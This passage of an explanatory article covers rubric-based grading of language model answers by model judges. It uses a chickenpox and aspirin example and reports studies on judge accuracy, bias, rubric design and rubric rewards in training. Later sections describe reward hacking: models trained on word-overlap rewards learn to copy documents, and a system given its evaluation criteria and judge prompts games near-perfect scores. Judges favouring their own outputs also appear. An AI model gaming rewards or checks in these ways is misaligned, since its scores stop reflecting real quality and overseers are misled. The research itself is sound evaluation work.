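| RubricBench | 78.0% | 80.2% |
| ResearchQA | 63.3% | 69.8% |
| RM-Bench | 72.9% | 79.2% |
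| RewardBench, hard chat questions | 76.6% | 81.0% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 62.5% | 75.9% |

This is good evidence that uncertain verdicts should count for less when the aim is to predict which answer people prefer. The study did not test whether its weights changed a ranking of models, or compare them with weights set by experts. The method also needs six verdicts per criterion instead of one.

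When a judge is uncertain whether an answer makes a prohibited claim, an expert should check the answer instead of the claim being given less weight. For example, a judge's verdicts might split four to two on whether "Any painkiller except ibuprofen will do" recommends aspirin, which P1 prohibits. Conformal weighting would reduce P1's influence on the score, but it would be more sensible to ask a pharmacist.

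In the same experiments, the quality of the criteria affected accuracy more than the weights did. On RubricBench, with Qwen 3.8 Max as the judge and equal weights, accuracy was 79.1% with human-checked rubrics and 53.8% with model-generated ones. Conformal weighting raised accuracy with the model-generated rubrics only to 55.1%.

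## The judge that decides whether each criterion is met

The scores for Answers A, B and C each depend on seven verdicts, and so far a careful judge has made all of them correctly. In most benchmarks the judge is a language model, and its errors directly affect the score.

### From prompt to verdict

HealthBench's grading instructions, which PRBench and several later studies reuse or adapt, are a fixed text with two gaps. A program fills one gap with the conversation, which ends with the answer to be graded, and the other with a single criterion. The model must return an explanation and a true-or-false value for whether the answer meets the criterion. For Answer B and P1, a good explanation would be that the answer tells the parent to give aspirin, and the value would be "true". The program then subtracts P1's 10 points. It makes a separate call to the model for each of the other six criteria.

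The judge writes its explanation before giving a verdict, and a reviewer can use the explanation to see which sentence the judge relied on. But Rao and Callison-Burch warn that such explanations are rationalizations after the fact and can't replace human review.

Sometimes the judge model returns text that the program can't read. Flathers and colleagues had their program search malformed replies for the verdict and leave out any verdict it could not recover. Using HealthBench's prompt unchanged, they measured a score of 0.157 for GPT-4.1 on the benchmark's 1,000 hard conversations, against OpenAI's published 0.16, so another team can closely reproduce an average score with the same prompt and judge.

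The prompt has no place for a source's text, so a judge applying E1 to Answer B would see the name of an NHS page but not its contents. A developer can add the page's text or let the judge abstain. Rao and Callison-Burch's software, Autorubric, allows a third verdict, "cannot assess", and lets the developer choose how it counts. If the judge can't assess E1 for the reference answer, skipping the criterion gives a score of 28 ÷ 28, or 1.00, while counting it as zero gives 28 ÷ 32, or 0.875. Skipping is fairer to an honest answer, but it would help an answer with an invented source just as much.

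### Compound criteria and "such as" lists

In HealthBench, an answer must satisfy every part of a criterion except examples that follow "such as", "for example" or "including". If a criterion says that iron tablets can cause stomach and bowel side effects "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation", an answer that mentions only cramps still meets it.

The open version of R4 lists warning signs after "such as". The exception makes each listed sign optional, but an answer still has to name two signs.

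If a criterion says "gives the dose, including the strength of the liquid", a judge following the exception could read "including" as introducing an optional example and accept "5 ml" alone. The wording "gives the dose and the strength of the liquid" avoids this.

### Agreement with experts

Akyürek and colleagues chose PRBench's judge by comparing three models with experts on 101 tasks. Each model and two experts marked every criterion for answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5:

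| Judge | Macro F1 | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|---|
| A second expert | 0.813 | 0.589 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.802 | 0.605 |
| o4-mini | 0.801 | 0.603 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.765 | 0.535 |

Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" verdicts and one for "not met". Each model's figure is an average over the two experts. Akyürek and colleagues picked o4-mini because it agreed with the experts about as well as the two experts agreed with each other, and it cost less to run than GPT-4.1.

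Matching a second expert's agreement rate is easier than it sounds, because a judge can do it while contradicting some verdicts that both experts share. Suppose two experts give the same verdict on 82 of 100 criteria. On the other 18, any yes-or-no verdict agrees with only one expert, so the judge agrees with each expert on 9 of them on average. To reach an average of 82 overall, it needs to match only 73 of the 82 shared verdicts, which leaves 9 criteria where it contradicts both experts. A judge that matched all 82 would average 91.

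Kappa counts every criterion equally, so it doesn't show whether those nine errors are minor or include the recommendation of aspirin. The experts can also all make the same mistake, and a judge that repeats it will have higher agreement with them.

Agreement with another model is even weaker evidence. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* measures its judges by their agreement with three frontier models and states that agreement is not the same as correctness. As a check, two people experienced with rubrics reviewed 50 HealthBench verdicts by one of these models, Claude Opus 4.6, and found no errors. That result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%. People may also be more likely to accept a verdict they are shown than to reach the same verdict on their own.

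### Judging the work of agents

Judging gets harder when the output is a long report or the record of an agent's work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 pairs of an output and a criterion. About two-thirds of the pairs came from research reports, which averaged 7,100 tokens (word-sized pieces of text), and the rest came from coding sessions, which averaged 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people labeled every pair independently. They agreed on 90.4% of the pairs (kappa 0.81) and rechecked the pairs they disagreed on against the evidence.

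The study uses balanced accuracy, so a judge can't score well by always giving the commoner verdict:

balanced accuracy = (share of met criteria judged "met" + share of unmet criteria judged "not met") ÷ 2

A judge that marked everything "met" would score 50%. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
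| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best models performed almost as well as the annotators, even though the annotators had an advantage because their own verdicts helped settle the correct labels. However, the criteria were cleaner than many in real use because Peng and colleagues had removed those that were subjective, combined several conditions or depended on missing information.

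The judge typically made two kinds of error. In the first, it accepted partial evidence as proof that a criterion was fully met. For example, one criterion prohibited a coding assistant from quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The assistant correctly refused to reveal a secret key, but told the user about the hidden rule behind the refusal. The judge passed the response because the assistant had revealed no secrets. In the second, the judge added a requirement that was not in the criterion, such as particular wording. In the chickenpox rubric, the first error would be to pass R4 for an answer that names only breathlessness. The second would be to fail R2 because an answer warns against aspirin without giving a reason.

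A model's strictness also changed with the task. GPT-5.4 tended to add requirements when judging the coding sessions but accepted near-matches in the research reports. Telling a judge to be stricter is an unreliable fix. On the coding sessions, a prompt that required each criterion to be met explicitly and completely raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. A developer who changes the instructions therefore has to retest them with the judge that will use them.

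### Judges that make the same mistakes

If judges make different mistakes, a panel can outvote them. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, looked for such differences between two designs. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no explanation. The study compared two of these, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three fast, low-priced language models. All of them judged the same 5,003 pairs of an answer and a criterion, drawn from seven benchmarks with human labels. Two sets of pairs used only yes-or-no criteria:

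| Judge | Chemistry answers (RiceChem) | Health answers (HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 81.0% | 77.1% |
| Decider | 80.3% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.8% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.1% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 79.2% | 76.4% |

Jev judged everything in the study for about six cents. The language models, judging one criterion at a time, cost 29 to 325 times as much and were often no more accurate.

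The other seven sets mostly used ordered scales. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each set, 84 in all, and compared them with the three language models' verdicts. Of the models' 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer. If the errors were independent, 50.3% would be expected to match, based on how often each model gave that answer elsewhere for the same criterion and correct label. The models matched 86.5% of the Decider's confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%.

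Some of these errors are debatable. Among answers rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on pairs the raters disagreed on. The criteria may also have left out conventions that the raters knew. On a set of learners' essays, people put 36% of their ratings in the top two levels, while Jev and the language models each put at most about 4% there. If every judge is harsher than the experts on the same criterion, the criterion's wording is the first thing to check.

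Peng and colleagues describe a more hopeful result. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding sessions, although low overlap is normal for accurate judges. If overlap means the errors two models share as a proportion of all the errors either makes, independent judges with these error rates would overlap by only about 4% and 7%, so these models shared three or four times as many errors as chance would produce. They still shared far fewer errors than the models in the other study. The models were stronger and the criteria clearer, so fewer cases misled all of them.

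Shared errors limit how accurate a panel of judges can be. Suppose three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the panel is wrong on 2.8% of verdicts. If instead every judge gets the same 4% of cases wrong and the remaining errors are independent, the panel is wrong about 5% of the time, and adding more judges can't bring that below 4%.

In the comparison with decision models, no panel was clearly more accurate than its best single member. Autorubric found something similar in tests on 80 chatbot conversations. A panel of Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.1 8B chose the correct label 57.1% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Gemini alone, because the two weaker models could outvote it. A panel makes most sense when its members are about equally good. Even then, disagreement is more informative than agreement because it shows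 which verdicts a person should check, while judges may agree only because they all misread the answer in the same way.

### One criterion per call or the whole rubric at once

Autorubric makes a separate call for each criterion and each judge, while other graders send several criteria together. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) adapts HealthBench's prompt to grade several criteria in one call. The adapted prompt numbers the criteria, requires an explanation and a verdict for each, and keeps HealthBench's rules for compound criteria and examples.

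Peng and colleagues tested six models as judges, comparing criteria judged separately with criteria judged in batches. For research reports, batching raised accuracy slightly in some cases and lowered it slightly in others. For coding sessions, every model lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than 10 points. The evidence for each criterion is scattered through a long record of the session, so a batched judge has to search for several things at once.

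Batching saves less money than the number of calls suggests. In the study of decision models, giving the language models the whole rubric at once cut the cost of GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash by about 45%, and the conclusions about accuracy stayed the same. DeepSeek's cost fell by only 18%, although a different mix of providers handled its second run. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* gives figures for HealthBench tasks:

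| Judge | Criteria per call | Calls per task | Tokens per task | Cost per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 11.6 | 21,321 | $133.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 11.6 | 17,093 | $99.70 |
| Gemma 4 31B | up to 3 | 4.3 | 5,498 | $0.77 |
| Gemma 4 26B | up to 3 | 4.3 | 5,514 | $0.45 |

Opus cost about 296 times as much as Gemma 4 26B but used only 3.9 times as many tokens. With the same batching and low reasoning effort as Gemma, it used 1.44 times as many. Batching and shorter reasoning together cut Opus's tokens by nearly two-thirds, but most of the price difference comes from the choice of model.

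Dev and colleagues, in their report for the research organization RAND, favor the simplest method, which is to give the model the whole rubric and ask for one overall score. They compared it with asking about one item at a time on 48 biology answers, each with 1 to 22 items to check. Error here is the average distance from the experts' score, as a share of the scale:

| Model | Whole rubric, one score | One item at a time |
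|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 |

The larger models did slightly better with the whole rubric and the smaller ones with single items. With so few answers, most of these differences could be due to chance. Dev and colleagues also had a model break two general rubrics into weighted subcriteria, and this made grading worse. For GPT-4.1, the error on a test of harmful outputs rose from 0.098 to 0.235. That is a reason to distrust subcriteria written by a model, but it gives little evidence about using separate calls for criteria that an expert has written.

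The report also measures only the total score, which can be correct even when two verdicts are wrong, if the errors cancel out. A developer who needs to know whether an answer recommends aspirin could not tell from the total. Batching a few minor criteria is reasonable for short answers, but each criterion should get a separate call to the judge when the record is long or the error is dangerous, as with P1.

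### Biases measured on single criteria

Different judges can give the same answers different scores. Flathers and colleagues had three models grade 20 systems' answers to 610 mental-health conversations. The judges ranked the systems in almost the same order, with a Kendall's tau of at least 0.93 between any two judges. But Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the top system 0.695, while GPT-4.1 gave it 0.600 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave it 0.586. A published score therefore means little without the name of the judge, and two scores are comparable only if the same judge gave both.

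A judge that scores all answers leniently can appear to favor its own. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored its own answers 0.122 higher on average than the other two judges did, but it scored other models' answers higher by about the same amount. Correcting for this leniency reduced the gap to 0.006, which is indistinguishable from zero. After the same correction, the other two judges also showed no distinguishable preference for their own answers.

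Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested judges on criteria that a program can check, such as formatting instructions, and did find that they favored their own outputs. When an output failed a criterion, a judge could be more than 50% more likely to pass it wrongly if the output was its own. On HealthBench, whose criteria a program can't check, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. These are the worst cases, so they don't contradict the finding that three particular judges showed almost no bias. Where possible, a developer should still use a judge from a different family than the systems under test. Pombal and colleagues found that panels of judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

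When a criterion has several levels, the judge may favor an option because of its place in the list. Autorubric shuffles the options by default. In its tests on chatbot conversations, turning shuffling off lowered accuracy by 0.4 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 4.3 for GPT-5.4 nano, but raised it by 4.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. Each setting had only one run, so some of these changes may be noise.

The closest measurement on length tested a criterion about length itself. Gemini 3 Flash recognized 70% of the chatbot responses labeled too brief but only 14% of those labeled too long, so as a judge it would seldom apply a penalty for wordiness.

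### Labeled examples and repeated runs

A developer can show the judge some example answers with correct verdicts. Autorubric picks equal numbers of "met" and "not met" examples where it can, to avoid biasing the judge toward one verdict. On 819 verdicts about chemistry answers, five examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%. They corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong. A much smaller model that other researchers had trained on this task reached 86.8%, so a large set of labeled answers may be more useful as training data than as examples in a prompt.

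Repeating a judgment and taking the majority verdict removes some random variation, but it doesn't correct a judge that consistently misreads a criterion. The random variation can be considerable. In a small check, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same verdict twice on only 71 of 82 pairs. Peng and colleagues found that voting helped most on coding sessions and that nearly all the gain came within three to five votes. On Autorubric's chatbot conversations, repeated votes helped Gemini by at most 1.1 points and made GPT-5.4 nano worse.

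### False alarms on a rare claim

These error rates matter most for rare, dangerous claims. Suppose a developer checks 2,000 answers for P1, and 20 of them (1%) really recommend aspirin. The judge catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the safe answers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends aspirin | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Safe | 99 | 1,881 | 1,980 |
| Total | 117 | 1,883 | 2,000 |

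The judge is right on 95% of the answers, yet 85% of its flags are false. It flags 5.85% of answers, nearly six times the true rate. If P1 is a gate, the false flags give 99 safe answers a score of zero. They also make differences between systems look smaller. If a second system recommended aspirin twice as often, the judge would flag 6.7% of its answers, only slightly more than the first system's 5.85%.

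A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 can correct the total. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of safe answers that it leaves alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for model judges:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this example, that is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.0085 ÷ 0.85, which is exactly 1%.

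The correction needs accurate error rates, which come from answers that people have labeled. If the developer had tested the judge on 100 safe answers and counted five false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. The corrected rate of aspirin advice could then be anything from zero to more than 4%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the result becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the correction then divides by a number close to zero.

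The formula can give a negative rate if the judge flags fewer answers than its false-alarm rate alone predicts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. Its judge, GPT-5.4, decided whether pairs of items were similar, and its estimated specificity of 0.968 was based on only three errors in 94 pairs. The error rates must also hold for the answers under test. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that if risky content is harder to judge, error rates from a convenient sample will be misleading.

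A judge can also miss defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge of automated transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. When such a judge flags almost nothing, the true defect rate could be low or high.

Correcting the total doesn't show which 18 of the 117 flagged answers are dangerous. A second judge with the same error rates would cut the 99 false alarms to about five and keep 16 of the 18 real cases, but only if its errors were independent of the first judge's. For severe criteria, it is safer to have a person read all 117, which is about 6% of the answers. That removes the false alarms but doesn't find the two missed cases. Reading 200 of the unflagged answers at random would have only a 20% chance of finding at least one of them. Searching the unflagged answers for aspirin and its brand names and reading the matches would be more efficient,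 although the search would miss a recommendation that is only implied.

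## Writing a rubric and testing what it measures

A judge that never misread an answer would still give full marks to the chickenpox reference answer plus "She can go back to school tomorrow", because no criterion mentions school. Better judging can't fix a gap in the rubric itself. An author is more likely to find such gaps by working in this order:

1. State what the scores are for and who will read the answers.
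2. Draft the required facts, prohibited claims and evidence requirements from reliable sources, then read answers of varied quality and look for anything missing.
3. Split the draft into separate criteria and word each one so that a stranger could apply it.
4. Have a second expert review the list.
5. Try the rubric on answers with known faults.
6. Revise it, and repeat the trial after every change.

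### Purpose, reader and first draft

The choice of criteria depends on the rubric's purpose. A developer choosing between two good systems needs criteria that good answers sometimes fail. If the purpose is to block dangerous advice, the rubric must include P1 even if no current system recommends aspirin.

The criteria also depend on who will read the answer. In PRBench, the benchmark of finance and law tasks, experts wrote all the questions, but 47% of the legal ones are written from a non-expert's point of view. Akyürek and colleagues also encouraged the experts to hint at the relevant jurisdiction, which makes the criteria less subjective. The chickenpox question has no such hint, although a parent in Melbourne gets stricter advice on ibuprofen than one in Manchester. The author can name the country in the question or word R3 so that it accepts both countries' advice.

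Researchers disagree about whether rubric writers should see answers before drafting. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, showed annotators only the instruction, so that no particular answer could influence the criteria. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, gave a sample answer to the model that drafted the rubrics, because criteria drafted from the question alone tended to be generic or unrelated to what systems write. A rubric writer can get both benefits by drafting from sources first and reading answers afterwards. Those answers should stay out of the final test, since the rubric will fit them better than new ones.

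### Five writing rules

Akyürek and colleagues gave their experts five rules. The examples here are invented for the chickenpox rubric:

| Rule | Bad | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive: correct and precise | "Recommends ibuprofen for the fever" | "Says to avoid ibuprofen unless a doctor advises it" |
| Mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive: no repeats and no gaps | "Says not to give aspirin" and "Warns that aspirin is unsafe for her", with nothing about school | One criterion on aspirin and one on staying off school until the blisters have scabbed over |
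| Atomic: one thing per criterion | "Gives the dose and says when to get help" | One criterion for each |
| Objective: most readers would reach the same verdict | "Is clear about when to get help" | "Names at least two signs that call for urgent help" |
| Self-contained: the judge needs no other information | "Gives the correct dose" | "Gives the dose as 5 ml of the 250 mg/5 ml liquid, or as 250 mg" |

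One PRBench criterion follows the last rule. It requires the correct definition of a bank's liquidity ratio and includes the formula, so the judge doesn't have to know it.

The rule against repeats is meant to stop a rubric from penalizing the same mistake twice. Read strictly, it forbids including both R2 and P1, even if the rubric's author intends one mistake to lose points under both.

The rules also conflict with each other. Splitting criteria and closing gaps both make a rubric longer, and each extra criterion costs money to judge and adds another chance of error. *Rubricon* therefore recommends using the fewest criteria sufficient for the task.

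### What a second expert can find

In PRBench, a second expert reviewed and edited each rubric and sent feedback to its author. Each rubric then went through an automatic check for breaches of the writing rules. Finally, experts who had not written the task marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree" based on whether it was well constructed, accurate and relevant, and gave a short reason. They accepted 93.9% of the criteria.

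That rate is high for a single criterion, but a PRBench rubric averages nearly 18 criteria. If the rejected criteria were spread at random, about two-thirds of the rubrics would contain at least one. They probably cluster in the weaker rubrics, so the true share of affected rubrics should be lower.

The check has a more serious limit, which is that it can't show what is missing. An expert who reads the seven chickenpox criteria and agrees with each one has not been asked about school. To find omissions, the second expert should write a separate list before seeing the first. Comparing the lists also gives a rough estimate of what both experts missed, by a method that ecologists use to count animals:

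estimated total = facts on the first list × facts on the second list ÷ facts on both

Suppose the two experts' lists have eight and six facts, with four in common. The estimated total is 12, but the lists together contain 10 different facts, so about two are probably missing from both. The estimate will be too low if both experts think of the same obvious facts first.

Zhang and colleagues also had two annotators work independently, and a senior reviewer merged their versions, keeping only the criteria that had consensus. This removes personal preferences, but in a safety rubric the most valuable criterion may cover a danger that only one expert thought of, so the experts should discuss such a criterion before dropping it.

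### Rubrics written by models

Experts are expensive, so many developers ask a model to write the rubric. *RubricBench* measures how much worse the results are. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers for which people's preferences are known. Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Judges picked the better answer without a rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with one written by people:

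| Judge | No rubric | Judge's own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Across the seven judges tested, accuracy was 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with the judges' own. Generating more rubrics did not help. GPT-4o mini scored 48.0% with four of its own rubrics and 46.8% with 32, both below the 50% expected from guessing. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two human criteria.

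The gap was still 25 points when Pan and colleagues used the newer Qwen 3.8 Max as the judge on the same benchmark, though newer models may write better rubrics.

The five rubric-generation methods recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they produced matched nothing on the human list. Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched criteria hallucinations. That term is too harsh, because a second expert would also have chosen some different criteria, but the accuracy figures show that the models' choices were worse for this purpose.

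In some cases, the model's rubric reversed the verdict. One user asked for code to convert "all the cases" of one database language into another. The human rubric required the answer to say that full coverage wasn't realistic and to list the cases it covered. The model's rubric required particular software libraries and complete coverage, so it favored an answer that falsely claimed to handle everything.

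Another user asked what 120,000 would grow to in 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric favored asking for the rate, while the model's rubric favored an answer that assumed 3%. This case is less clear, since some users would like an example calculation if the answer labels the rate as an assumption.

Even with human rubrics, the judges were wrong roughly one time in six. In one case, the judge noted that an answer failed an essential requirement but still chose it for its better explanation, an error that can't occur when a program adds up separate verdicts.

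*RubricHub* describes a more careful drafting process. Li and colleagues produced about 110,000 rubrics by having several models draft criteria from a question and a sample answer, merging the drafts, and then comparing two excellent answers to find criteria that separate them. The last step might replace "Is the code correct?" with a test of whether the code handles an unusual input efficiently. The rubrics are hard enough that Qwen3-235B, a large open model, averages only about 0.6.

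A harder criterion isn't always better, because the user may not need efficient code. The rubrics are also long. Those for medicine and writing average more than 30 criteria, although the paper's quality guidelines recommend 3 to 25.

*Rubricon* sets three aims for a rubric. It should separate better answers from worse ones (discrimination), cover the errors that systems actually make (coverage), and still find faults in the answers of future, stronger models (headroom). To measure discrimination, the program compares sample answers from a strong model and a weak one:

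edge = share of strong-model answers that meet the criterion − share of weak-model answers that meet it

If all five strong answers warn against aspirin and one of the three weak answers does, R2 has an edge of 1 − 0.33, or 0.67. If every answer recommends paracetamol, R1 has an edge of 0. The program writes five rubrics, keeps the one with the highest average edge, adds missing criteria, and removes any criterion with an edge below −0.10.

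This method is sensible for building a ranking but risky for a safety check. A criterion against recommending aspirin has no edge if none of the sample answers recommends it. A useful criterion can even have a negative edge if it penalizes a fault that is more common in strong models, such as excessive length, and the program would then delete it.

*Rubricon* used rubrics written by GPT-5.1 to rank answers from eight newer and older models, then compared the rankings with those from expert rubrics. The average rank correlation over four benchmarks was 0.428, against 0.393 for the best rival method. The largest gain in the first round of refinement came from generating deliberately weak answers and turning their faults into criteria. A correlation of 0.43 still leaves much disagreement about which answers are better, and the paper recommends that experts always review the results.

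Expert-written rubrics are an imperfect standard. *Rubricon* excludes one benchmark's chemistry tasks because the expert criteria were vague or treated numerical precision inconsistently. It also reports that expert-written answers in HealthBench did not score highly under HealthBench's own rubrics.

A good compromise is to have an expert write the first list and a model suggest additions. Starting from the model's list saves more time but makes it easier for the expert to approve a poor selection.

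### Testing the finished rubric

A finished rubric should pass three tests. A good answer should keep its score when someone rewords it, an answer with one planted error should lose the right points, and padding should gain nothing. The chickenpox rubric does not pass all of them, even with a careful judge:

| Test answer | What should happen | Points out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A, with the NHS page cited for its dose | full marks | 32 |
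| Reference without the "not" before "give aspirin" | a large loss | 14 |
| Reference with "10 ml" instead of "5 ml" | a large loss | 28 |
| Answer A with two 5 ml spoonfuls instead of one | a large loss | 28, the same as before |
| Reference plus "She can go back to school tomorrow" | some loss | 32 |
| Answer C plus "Get help if you are worried" | no gain | 14, the same as before |

Doubling the dose lowers the reference answer's score by only 4 points and doesn't change Answer A's score. E1 is the only criterion that covers the dose, and Answer A has already failed it by citing no source. The author could fix this by adding a heavily penalized prohibited claim, "gives more than the recommended dose", and could add another for the advice about school.

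When a test fails, a person should apply the rubric to the same answer. If the person's verdicts give the expected score, the model judge made the error. If they don't, the fault is in the rubric. A few tests prove little, since a judge that catches all 30 planted errors could still miss up to about 10% of such errors in the long run.

In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu ran similar tests on HealthBench and WildBench, another benchmark for open-ended answers. They negated sentences, deleted them or added irrelevant ones. Negating sentences lowered scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. If these slopes describe the change from no negated sentences to all of them, negating one sentence in ten would lower the score by about 0.04 to 0.06. That is an average, so it doesn't show that negating the one sentence about aspirin would carry a large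 penalty.

Irrelevant additions had much less effect. Sharma and colleagues often had to perturb more than 35% of the sentences before the score fell by a quarter. This is partly expected, because an extra sentence doesn't remove any required fact. But it is a weakness if the reader has to find one warning in a long answer. A rubric author could add a length limit or a criterion such as "warns against aspirin in the first three sentences".

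### Systems that know the criteria

A rubric that passes these tests can still become unreliable once developers know what it contains. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) built a report-writing system called CRUCIBLE and gave it access to parts of its own evaluation. They tested it on 19 report requests from TREC 2024, with nuggets written by human assessors, and used Auto-ARGUE as the judge, which checks a report's nuggets and citations.

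CRUCIBLE normally guesses which facts a report will need and looks for sentences that supply them. When Dietz and colleagues removed every sentence that failed Auto-ARGUE's own citation check, the citation score rose by between 18% and 20%. When they replaced the guesses with the assessors' nuggets, nugget recall rose by between 44% and 59%. Given both the nuggets and the judge's prompts, CRUCIBLE could score between 0.97 and 0.99 on nuggets, relevance and citations.

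The reports did not improve to the same degree. The researchers compared one ordinary report with one that used the inside knowledge and could not agree on which contained more relevant facts, although one of them trusted the second report's citations more. The TREC 2025 results are more informative. In one track, the citation filter raised the automatic support score from 0.83 to 0.99, and the different approaches then scored almost the same. In another, human scores for the group's methods ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The tasks differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that near-perfect automatic scores can hide large differences between methods.

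Developers can gain this advantage without cheating. CRUCIBLE correctly guessed some of the nuggets, such as the amount a court ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson. Such guesses should be more common when a similar model drafts the rubric. Knowing the criteria can also lead to real improvements, since a system that checks its citations before answering may be more useful.

Dietz and colleagues recommend blind evaluation on platforms that keep the test material hidden. But outsiders can't check a hidden rubric for errors. PRBench avoids part of this problem by publishing its 1,100 tasks and keeping a separate private set. A system that does much better on the public tasks than on the private ones has probably trained on the public tasks.

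### Rubrics as training rewards

Some developers train a model directly on rubric scores. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question and a judge scores them. Each answer then gets an advantage:

advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If Answers A, B and C formed a group, A's advantage would be +1.41 and the other two would each get −0.71. Training would then discourage recommending aspirin (B) and leaving out advice (C) equally. If a gate set B's score to zero, B would get −1.22 and C would get 0. If all the answers had the same score, the model would learn nothing from them, so a rubric for training needs to be hard enough that the answers don't all get the top score.

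Rubric rewards improve scores. In their work on ARES, Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model in several ways and averaged its results on seven benchmarks. Rubric rewards gave an average of 52.7, compared with 49.7 for ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers from the same data. Rewards based only on whether an answer was right gave 48.3, but that comparison used different questions. The gains from rubrics were largest in following instructions and answering health questions, while scores on a test of general knowledge fell slightly.

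The *RubricHub* results show that the gains can be large but narrow. Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model that scored 69.3 on HealthBench, compared with GPT-5's 67.2. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with definite answers, it scored 58.5, compared with GPT-5's 85.7. The model evidently learned to write answers that do well under rubrics without catching up in scientific knowledge. That may still make it more helpful to patients, but the HealthBench score alone doesn't prove it.

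Training with only positive criteria gave a score of 66.2 on HealthBench, and adding penalties lowered it to 63.2. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the judge's low accuracy in grading negative criteria. If a judge often flags safe advice as dangerous, training teaches the model to avoid safe answers. A developer who wants to penalize a few serious dangers should use a stronger judge for those criteria.

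For other criteria, a cheap judge is often enough. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* trained models with various judges and found that using Gemma 4 26B gave 95% of the best available improvement on average, at about 1% of the reference judges' grading cost. A judge's agreement with the reference judges did not always predict how well the trained model scored. GPT-oss 20B agreed with them better than Grok 4.20 did, but the model trained with GPT-oss scored 0.37 on HealthBench, compared with 0.46 for the one trained with Grok. Very weak judges could do harm, and one left the smallest model well below its starting score.

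Training can also teach a model to exploit a flaw in the reward. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained models to answer questions from supplied documents, replacing a judge's criteria with word-overlap measures that take little compute. The models learned to copy the documents. On medical research questions, their accuracy fell from 0.51 before training to 0.21 after, counting only answers that the models stated themselves. A judge that checks only for support would pass the copied text, because a copied sentence always agrees with its source.

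In a controlled test, an attempted fix that penalized bad formatting raised the copying rate to 0.99, compared with 0.27 when Nagori only cleaned up the outputs. A model remained accurate when it stated its answer before copying. A rubric that required both the correct conclusion and a supporting source would have penalized the answers that omitted the conclusion.

### What a checklist leaves out

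An answer can meet every criterion and still be poor. The chickenpox advice could come in a confusing order, or the warning about aspirin could follow ten paragraphs on the history of vaccines. Zhang and colleagues concede that yes-or-no criteria may not capture quality in subjective work such as creative writing.

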